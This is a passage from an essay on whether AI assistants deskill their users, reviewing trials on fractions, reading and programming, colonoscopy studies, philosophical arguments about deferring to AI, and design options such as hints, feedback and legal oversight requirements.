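This trial had a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions could solve three with the assistant's help but not without it. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If everyone excluded had stayed in and solved none of the last three problems, both groups would have scored about 55%.

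A second trial, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems beforehand and excluding people based on the results. The people without AI also got a sidebar with worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the assistant. A third trial gave 201 people reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

| Unaided problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
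|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

With the flaw fixed, the gap in fractions solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still significant, but the difference in skipping was not. In the reading trial, both differences were significant.

Giving up explains only part of the harm. In each trial, the extra skipping was about half as large as the shortfall in problems solved. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, wrong answers would still account for the other half of the shortfall.

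The trials probably show missed practice more than lost ability. The people without AI had just worked through a series of problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many of the others had been copying answers. In the second trial, people who used the assistant mainly for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the first, but the first test had only one-step problems, and two of the three on the final test were harder. People without AI scored about the same on both, presumably because practice made up for the added difficulty.

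Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second trial how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that hints do little harm, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it. They practised unaided, just like the people without AI, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than that group. The assistant can't have caused that difference, so they were probably more able or more determined. The groups had scored similarly on the test beforehand, but that test had only three easy problems, so it couldn't distinguish people who were good from those who were very good.

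Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. After watching an assistant solve problems in seconds, people may find their own work slow. They may also never find out what they can do on their own. A simpler explanation is that people were annoyed at losing a useful tool partway through a task that paid the same whether or not they kept trying. Removing a sidebar of worked examples only partly rules this out, since few people would miss it as much as an assistant that could give them every answer.

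### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

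The programmers with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, and they weren't significantly faster. Some had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught the group without AI how Trio works.

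They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
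| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own approach, so the table is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence. Still, the groups in the first and last rows both let the assistant write the code, but the two people who then asked about it scored more than twice as high and took less than five minutes longer.

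Shen and Tamkin also compared people who pasted in the assistant's code with people who typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. So a design that only stops people from copying text probably would not help them learn.

### Plain and guarded tutors

In 2025 Bastani and colleagues published a trial comparing two AI tutors for high-school mathematics. One gave students whatever they asked for, while the other guided them without giving full solutions. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), students with the unrestricted tutor did better during practice than students without AI, but worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. They didn't recognise that their performance had declined.

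Maier and colleagues say the guardrails prevented this loss, while Liu and colleagues say they only partly reduced it. In both accounts, students with the guarded tutor did no better than students who had no AI. But Maier and colleagues also cite a trial in which students learned more from an AI tutor built on good teaching practice than from active learning in class, so an assistant can improve learning as well as avoid harming it.

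Guardrails also have drawbacks. Withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and students can often get the answers elsewhere. The learning modes that AI companies now offer could have the same problems.

### Showing people what they have handed over

Maier and colleagues kept full answers available but tried to change how people decide when to ask for them. In August 2026 they had 704 people in the United Kingdom practise fraction problems and then solve six more alone. One group had no AI. The others had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only when asked.

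Some of these people also received feedback about their own thinking, which psychologists call metacognitive feedback. After each practice problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding next time. The message didn't specify how much help to ask for. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A fifth group received both the feedback and the points.

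| Group | Share of practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers and improved unaided results. With the groups combined, people who received feedback solved about 66% of the final problems, compared with 60% for people who had the assistant without feedback. Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for one full answer after another. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The points made people use the assistant less overall, but didn't significantly change either main result.

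The evidence that feedback improved unaided results is fairly weak. Maier and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With a two-sided test, the result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People who received feedback also did only about as well as those who had no AI. Still, the feedback took only a few seconds to read and didn't involve withholding anything.

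Access to the assistant did no statistically significant harm by itself, since 62% and 65% are too close to tell apart in groups of this size. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings, because Maier and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of at least 0.3 standard deviations and could easily have missed a harm as small as the 0.2 in Liu and colleagues' second fraction trial.

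Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for a full answer was a form of friction. Fewer than 40% of the people who had only the assistant ever asked for one. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, by contrast, most of the assistant's users said they had used it mainly for answers. Earlier research found that people offload less when offloading takes even slightly more effort.

This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, because no group had an assistant that gave full answers unasked. Other differences between the two trials could also explain the result. Maier and colleagues told people in advance that they would take a test without the assistant, which gave them a good reason to practise. In their second trial, Liu and colleagues told people to feel free to ask for "hints, answers, or solutions".

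If the suggestion is right, this friction inconveniences users far less than a 30-second wait, because anyone who wants the answer can just ask for it. It would still be pointless for the man asking about verapamil and Paxlovid, who isn't trying to learn pharmacology. Maier and colleagues likewise recommend it for learning, and think an immediate answer is better for someone who just wants to finish a task.

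### Doctors before and after AI

A trial lasting an hour can't show whether experienced people lose skills they have had for years. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians had lost skills after using AI and found only one study, which was observational.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a relative fall of about a fifth.

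The fall may have had other causes, such as a change in the patients or the season. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the number of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

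| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the phase before AI and the phase after it. This wasn't a randomised trial either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors also had more than a year to improve in other ways, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

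Budzyń and colleagues looked at unaided procedures during a period when the doctors were using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors, who found no more polyps with AI than without it, may never have relied on it much. Even a temporary loss would matter to a patient whose doctor examines her without AI at a time when he uses it on most of his other patients.

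Surveys are less useful than either study. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026) surveyed 421 Chinese undergraduates and found that those who used AI more rated their own critical thinking more highly. A 2025 survey by Gerlich, which Shen and Tamkin cite, linked frequent use to worse critical thinking. Neither survey establishes causation, and people are poor judges of this effect, as the students with the unrestricted mathematics tutor showed.

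### The calculator reply

All the trials took the assistant away and measured what people could do alone. Someone who believes in cognitive extension can object that this is like testing Otto without his notebook. If an assistant is part of a person's thinking, her real ability is what she can do with it. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone regrets it, because using a calculator is faster and more accurate.

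*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, draws on a similar idea from research on extended cognition. People have always handed memory and calculation to tools, and this has often reorganised mental work rather than diminished it.

Maier and colleagues' trial gives this reply some support. During practice, people with only the assistant solved 77% of the problems, compared with 68% for people without AI. If we take the averages at face value, the assistant raised people's scores by 9 points while they had it and lowered them by 3 points afterwards. A person would then solve more problems overall as long as she had the assistant for more than a quarter of them.

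Some skills are not worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because a programmer can easily fix a syntax error by asking an AI or searching the web.

But a calculator takes over less than an assistant does, because its user still decides what to calculate and what the result means. *Position* points out that generative AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do, and argues that the danger is delegating this work without any structure. Liu and colleagues add that other skills build on fractions and reading. A child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do fractions for her.

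### When the tool is taken away

An assistant usually depends on a network connection and on a company that can change it, raise its price or withdraw it, whereas a calculator is cheap and works offline. An outage would be even more serious if Clark is right that a tool can be part of someone's mind.

How much an outage matters depends on whether the work can wait and how quickly people recover. A programmer can often put off a task for an hour, but a doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy can't. The Norwegian results suggest that doctors who already have a skill may return to roughly their old level. Trainees who have always had AI have no earlier unaided skill to recover, so hospitals have more reason to make them practise unaided than to worry about doctors who trained without AI.

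### Checking with a skill one no longer has

People also need skill while the assistant is working, because they have to recognise its mistakes. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, makes this point about programming in its account of the trial. The assistant's users did worst on questions about finding errors, which programmers have to do when they review AI-written code.

This is a problem for the idea that people can safely use a tool without thinking about it as long as they would notice it failing, because such use could gradually remove their ability to notice. Naeem and Hauser's cardiologist noticed the surgical AI's bad suggestion because of what she had learned in training. If years of relying on the AI wear that knowledge away, the same suggestion will look ordinary to her. A younger surgeon may never have had that knowledge.

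It is also a problem for the calculator reply even if we judge only what a person and a tool can do together, because that includes catching the tool's errors. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and a programmer corrects half of its mistakes without spoiling any right answers. Together they are right 95% of the time. If she loses skill and corrects only a fifth of the mistakes, that falls to 92%.

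But the loss shrinks as assistants improve. With an assistant that is right 99% of the time, the same decline in her skill would lower their joint accuracy only from 99.5% to 99.2%. And where AI is much better than the person, as in Microsoft's test on very hard medical cases, her corrections may do more harm than good. So the need to check the AI's work is a good reason to preserve a skill only while people can still improve that work.

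People don't need the whole skill to check an assistant's work. Someone who has forgotten how to do long division can still catch a slip on a calculator by making a rough estimate. In programming, checking probably requires understanding the main concepts and being able to read code. The people who asked the assistant only about concepts kept much of that ability, and they were nearly as fast as those who had it write everything.

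The man with the two prescriptions has no such skill to lose, because he could never judge drug interactions himself. He depends on his pharmacist's skill. If pharmacists stop learning interactions and look them up with the same assistant he uses, he could ring the pharmacy to check its answer and get the same wrong one.

### Minutes and years

The fraction and reading trials lasted about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's lasted about an hour. Participants in all of them took the final test straight away, so the trials can't show whether the effects would have lasted until the next day. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a more lasting loss.

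Small effects could add up over years of daily use. Liu and colleagues think handing over one problem may make the next feel harder to do alone, so people hand over more. People might also adapt by learning which tasks to keep for themselves or by practising the cognitive hygiene Clark recommends. The lack of long trials doesn't favour the calculator reply, because nobody has shown that people do well with assistants over many years either.

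Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none about deskilling. Researchers in education, psychology and medicine publish elsewhere, so the search understates how much research on deskilling exists, but it suggests that the people who build AI systems have paid the subject little attention.

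A long trial would also be hard to run, because its control group would have to avoid AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI for a single session used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. Researchers could instead give every trainee an assistant and vary its design. For example, it could offer guidance first to some trainees and full answers to others. After a year, researchers could test the trainees with the assistant, without it, and with a version that sometimes makes mistakes.

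## Whether independent judgement matters in itself, and who should set the friction

Most reasons for preserving people's skills depend on assistants sometimes failing or being unavailable, so these reasons weaken as assistants improve. Some philosophers think people should do part of their own thinking even when an assistant would do it better. If they are right, developers have a reason to add friction however accurate assistants become.

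### A duty to oneself

Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, defend this view for undergraduates writing humanities papers, which weigh reasons for a conclusion, such as that eating meat is wrong. They find the usual objections to having a chatbot write these papers too weak. It isn't cheating if the professor allows it. The worry that students won't always have a chatbot resembles teachers' old warning that pupils wouldn't always have a calculator, which proved wrong. Students may lose an ability, but not every lost ability is worth regretting. London's taxi drivers memorise 25,000 streets, but drivers who follow directions on a phone also get around fine.

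Aylsworth and Castro find an ability that people should not give up in the ethics of Immanuel Kant, the 18th-century German philosopher. Kant used the word "humanity" for the capacity to set one's own ends, or goals, and pursue them. He held that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, in themselves as well as in others. The argument has four steps:

1. People have a duty to cultivate their humanity, because it is valuable for its own sake.
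2. Someone who has a duty to cultivate something should take a good and unique opportunity to do so, unless they have a good reason not to.
3. Writing one's own humanities papers is such an opportunity.
4. So students should write their own humanities papers.

To support the first step, Aylsworth and Castro adapt an argument from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. They argue that anyone who denies that the capacity to evaluate ends is valuable has to give reasons, and so relies on that capacity. The argument is not conclusive, because people can rely on something, such as a bus, without valuing it for its own sake. James Griffin's thought experiment may be more persuasive. He imagines handing all his decisions to a benevolent despot who would make him much happier, and says he would still rather decide for himself. Someone who would choose the despot has little reason to accept the first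 step.

The second step doesn't require people to take every opportunity. David Velleman describes a swimmer who goes to the pool two mornings a week and wakes up one day not feeling like it. Velleman thinks that if the swimmer treats this as reason enough to stay in bed, he was never committed to swimming. Aylsworth and Castro say the same of a student who has time to write a paper and a professor ready to comment on it, but has ChatGPT write it. They think the opportunity is rare because students are just starting to choose careers and values for themselves. The opportunity also depends on the teacher, who has to set questions worth answering and read the answers carefully.

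This leaves people free to use assistants for most things. Aylsworth and Castro don't object to a machine correcting spelling, planning a route or writing up a travel expenses claim. Drug interactions are like London's streets in this respect, so the man asking about verapamil and Paxlovid has no duty to work out the answer himself. But suppose he learns that he can take a different antiviral, which is safe with verapamil and has unpleasant side effects. How much discomfort he will accept for a quicker recovery is a question about his own ends, so by this argument he has a reason to answer it himself.

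A developer who accepted the argument would therefore add friction to a fairly small set of questions. For example, if a woman asks whether to give up her job to look after her father, the assistant might ask what matters most to her before advising her. It would have a reason to ask this no matter how good its advice was.

### Sticker's objections

In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026), Martin Sticker criticises the argument. Aylsworth and Castro's *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026) defends it against three of his objections: that their idea of humanity is ambiguous, that the argument absurdly implies every student must specialise in the humanities, and that Kantians should instead ask whether people who use AI treat others as mere means.

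The charge of ambiguity looks the most serious. In the 2024 paper, humanity is something every person has and cannot forfeit, but also something students need to cultivate. Someone who never writes an essay still has humanity in the first sense. Aylsworth and Castro could say that everyone has the capacity and some people develop it further. They would then have to explain why being better at using the capacity has the same special value as having it.

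The objection about specialising is easier to answer, because the duty is what Kant called an imperfect duty. It requires people to do something sometimes and to some extent, so an engineering student might fulfil it in a single philosophy course. But the more freedom the duty allows, the harder it is to say that she must write any particular paper herself.

Sticker's own proposal is that being useful to others has value, and that AI may threaten both some workers' usefulness and their status as ends in themselves. This could be true even if Aylsworth and Castro are right about students. It is relevant to employers, but it doesn't settle how much an assistant's user should think for herself.

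### Deferring to a better source

People follow doctors' advice and maps without working everything out themselves, and most would think it foolish to do otherwise. On a controversial question, a person can accept the experts' conclusions, evaluate the evidence herself, or give up on finding an answer. Michael Huemer argues in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) that evaluating the evidence oneself is usually the worst of the three. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* goes further, arguing that people should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons on the subject, and that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking helps conspiracy theories spread.

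*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the case for deferring to AI, which rests on track records. If a source is reliably more accurate than its user, the user risks losing accuracy by mixing in their own judgement, as when a physician overrules a better diagnostic system.

Preemptionism is the view that a person should replace her own reasons with the AI's answer. Lange rejects it and thinks the person should treat the answer as one strong reason among others. People may assume that a successful AI system has already considered everything they know, when it hasn't. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis no longer has any reasons to examine. Lange also says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, but this is less true now that some models often decline to answer.

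A user's own view can still help her decide which answers to check, just as writing down a diagnosis first can help a physician. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, its user is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. She can be about 98% sure of an answer they agree on, but only about 89% sure of the assistant's answer when they disagree. She should still accept that answer if she has nobody else to ask. A preemptionist who sets her own view aside would be 95% sure in both cases.

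In practice, Lange would have people defer to an AI system with an established advantage except in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider.

The man with the two prescriptions could apply this list without knowing any pharmacology. He should hold off on relying on the assistant if nobody has tested it on drug questions, or if he started verapamil last week and the assistant may not have that information. But he would have to remember to check the list, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that many people wouldn't. Lange says the policy helps experts keep their skills because they have to watch for exceptions, but it would do so only if they did watch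 for them.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that people aren't obliged to rely on an AI system, even a highly accurate one, because it can't have genuine expertise. That may be right about the word "expertise", but a lost walker would be unwise to ignore a map, which has no expertise either.

A more important limit is that assistants have no track record on some questions. Testers can count how often an assistant is right about drug interactions, but not about whether someone should leave her job. In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya replies to Huemer that thinking through issues such as gun control is valuable partly because it helps form a "critical identity". Like Aylsworth and Castro, Vaidya values the thinking for more than the accuracy of its conclusions.

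Someone could reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would know better than people do even about how they should live. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes the view that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true. If choosing correctly is all that matters, a person should accept the offer from Griffin's despot, provided he really does choose better, but his accuracy isn't enough if it also matters that the choice is hers.

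People who make decisions about others have another reason to use their own judgement. In *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use*, Mühlhoff (2026) studies AI in grading and in ending contracts in public administration. He argues that users must be able to justify such decisions and take responsibility for them. A teacher who accepts an AI's grades without reading the essays can't answer a student who asks why she failed, even if the grade is correct.

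### What a group loses when everyone defers

Even if each person does best by deferring, a group may do worse when all its members defer. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, asks why anyone should evaluate a claim when someone at least as reliable has already done so. He doubts that people must evaluate claims to understand things. A student can learn how an epidemic spreads by following a teacher's derivation without questioning it. Practice isn't a full answer either, because someone who evaluates one claim only to get better at evaluating others still needs a reason to evaluate those.

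Dellsén argues that experts should think for themselves because other people rely on their agreement. About 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. Their agreement is strong evidence because so many of them evaluated the claim themselves. If they had all accepted it on the word of a few powerful colleagues, their agreement would be no better evidence than the word of those few.

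AI could weaken such agreement. Suppose five pharmacologists review whether two drugs interact, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If they all copy an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each pharmacologist becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90%. Their unanimity then adds no evidence beyond the assistant's answer.

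The advantage in accuracy disappears if the assistant is good enough. At 95% accuracy, the five who copy it do slightly better than the independent majority. Real experts' errors are also partly related, so their independent majority would be right less than 94% of the time. But people still need a way to find out that the assistant is right 95% of the time. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* describes a similar problem with using AI to detect misinformation. Computer scientists have to know that the selection process is reliable before they can trust the examples it selects, but they can confirm that only if they already know which examples are false. To test an assistant on drug interactions, developers need answers from people who worked them out without it.

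This doesn't require everyone to think independently. Dellsén says laypeople should defer to a reliable consensus, so the man with the prescriptions can trust what pharmacologists agree on. Disagreement isn't always useful either. In late 19th-century Germany, the followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering began a dispute about human vision that dominated the field into the 1920s, and neither side took compromise theories seriously. Dellsén thinks the dispute probably held research back.

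Researchers could test the collective argument by asking some panels of experts to judge a set of claims without an assistant and others to consult the same assistant first. They could then compare how often each panel's majority was wrong and how often all its members missed the same error. They could also record who finds mistakes in widely used assistants. The argument would gain support if most of the finders were experts who had worked without an assistant. It would look much weaker if other AI systems found nearly all of the mistakes.

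### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, and an adult who wants a quick answer may reasonably resent an assistant that makes her guess first. The Kantian argument doesn't obviously entitle a developer to do this, since a company isn't automatically entitled to enforce people's duties to themselves. Aylsworth and Castro do want to ban chatbots completely for some assignments, partly because students can use permitted uses, such as rephrasing an awkward sentence, as an excuse and deceive themselves about how much of the work they have handed over. But those students asked to be taught when they enrolled in a course, unlike someone who buys an assistant.

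Some friction leaves the user's choices intact. She can ignore a note that the assistant found no source for its answer, whereas a compulsory 30-second wait takes away an option. The objection therefore applies mainly to waits, forced guesses and withheld answers, to a degree that depends on who controls them.

Fixed friction, which users can't turn off, is easiest to defend when a wrong answer could cause serious harm and the user couldn't tell it was wrong. A developer might therefore insist on a confirmation step for questions about drug interactions. But a pharmacist who asks 40 such questions a day would have to confirm all 40, although she needs the reminder least.

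Default friction starts on, but users can switch it off. The pharmacist would do so once and forget about it, while the man with the two prescriptions would probably never open the settings. This is much less paternalistic, but it fails when people are most tempted to switch the friction off. A student who has limited an assistant to hints all term can remove that limit the night before a deadline.

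She might prefer to choose her own friction in advance. In September she could set the assistant to give only hints with her coursework until after her exams, and have any change to that setting take a day to come into effect. The delay would frustrate her in December, but she would have imposed it on herself, much as Velleman's swimmer might commit to a swim by arranging to meet a friend at the pool. Aylsworth and Castro cite Paul Schofield's argument that people can wrong their future selves, who aren't there to consent. The setting would let her protect her future self, who has to sit the exams.

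Such a commitment works only for people who expect to be tempted, and she could still open another company's assistant. Laziness isn't always the cause, either. Aylsworth and Castro point out that students feel great pressure to get good grades. A student who arrives at university wanting to learn and grow can end up caring only about her average mark, which they call "value capture", a term borrowed from Nguyen. A setting in an assistant can do little about this.

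Developers could combine all three by requiring friction for a few dangerous questions, turning on hints by default when someone says she is studying, and letting anyone commit to more friction. Most other answers would need no friction beyond honest information about how reliable they are.

### Novices, experts and disabled users

Novices who want to learn have the best reason to accept friction. Aylsworth and Castro consider the objection that AI has made people better at chess and Go, since top players now study with it. They reply that players such as Magnus Carlsen mastered the game first. If those players had let a machine play for them as beginners, they would have had no skill to build on. But many novices aren't trying to learn. Someone filling in a tax form may just want it finished, and the assistant could ask her once whether she wants to learn how to do it.

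This reply seems to leave experts free to use AI as they like, but it is compatible with Dellsén's argument that experts are the people who most need to think for themselves. The reply concerns an expert's own abilities, while Dellsén's argument concerns what everyone else can infer from her opinion. A radiologist can use AI to improve her reading of scans. But when a hospital asks her for a second opinion, she should record her own view before she sees the AI's, or the hospital may count one opinion twice. Developers of professional tools could build that step into second opinions and leave it out elsewhere.

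Friction can help or hinder disabled users. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he becomes anxious, though he tries hard not to. His smartwatch detects the signs of an attack, buzzes and reminds him to take steps to calm down. The interruption helps him act as he already wants to. Telakivi and colleagues also warn that such devices can undermine users' autonomy, so it matters whether Ilari can decide what the watch reminds him of.

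Other interruptions would take away the help a person needs. Saira, the blind user of EarSpeak, can't wait 30 seconds to hear about an obstacle in front of her. Many people with limited use of their hands couldn't use a chatbot like the one Chen and Gero tested, which blurs its reply unless users hold down four keys. Disabled users should therefore be able to replace or remove a step without proving a disability, even if the developer requires it for everyone else. If the step guards against a dangerous error, the developer could offer another safeguard, such as a direct line to a pharmacist.

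### What companies offer and what European law requires

Developers have mostly made friction optional. OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025 that guides students with questions and hints, but users had to select it and could switch it off at any time. The following month OpenAI added reminders to take a break, which appeared automatically during long sessions. Those reminders address how long people use ChatGPT, not whether they believe a wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that relying on Claude can be acceptable for some tasks, but that it matters whether people would endorse that reliance on reflection. This resembles friction that users choose in advance, except that Claude often has to guess what they would endorse.

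Competition pushes companies to remove friction. Lange notes that the safeguards needed to justify deference may seem unrealistic when companies are under pressure to release products quickly and cheaply. Users notice pauses but seldom see the errors they prevent, so a company that adds friction may lose customers without getting credit for the benefit. *Position* calls for assistants that justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. These features are easier to sell than a compulsory wait because users can see how they help.

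A legal requirement could reduce this pressure by applying to every competitor. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to disregard or override that output. High-risk uses include recruitment and grading students. The article doesn't generally cover a member of the public asking a general-purpose assistant about his pills. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

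The article doesn't prescribe a particular kind of friction, so a provider might try to satisfy the part about automation bias with a warning or a training course. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken such a course, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Regulators could get better evidence by asking providers to plant errors in a test version of the system and report how many the overseers catch.
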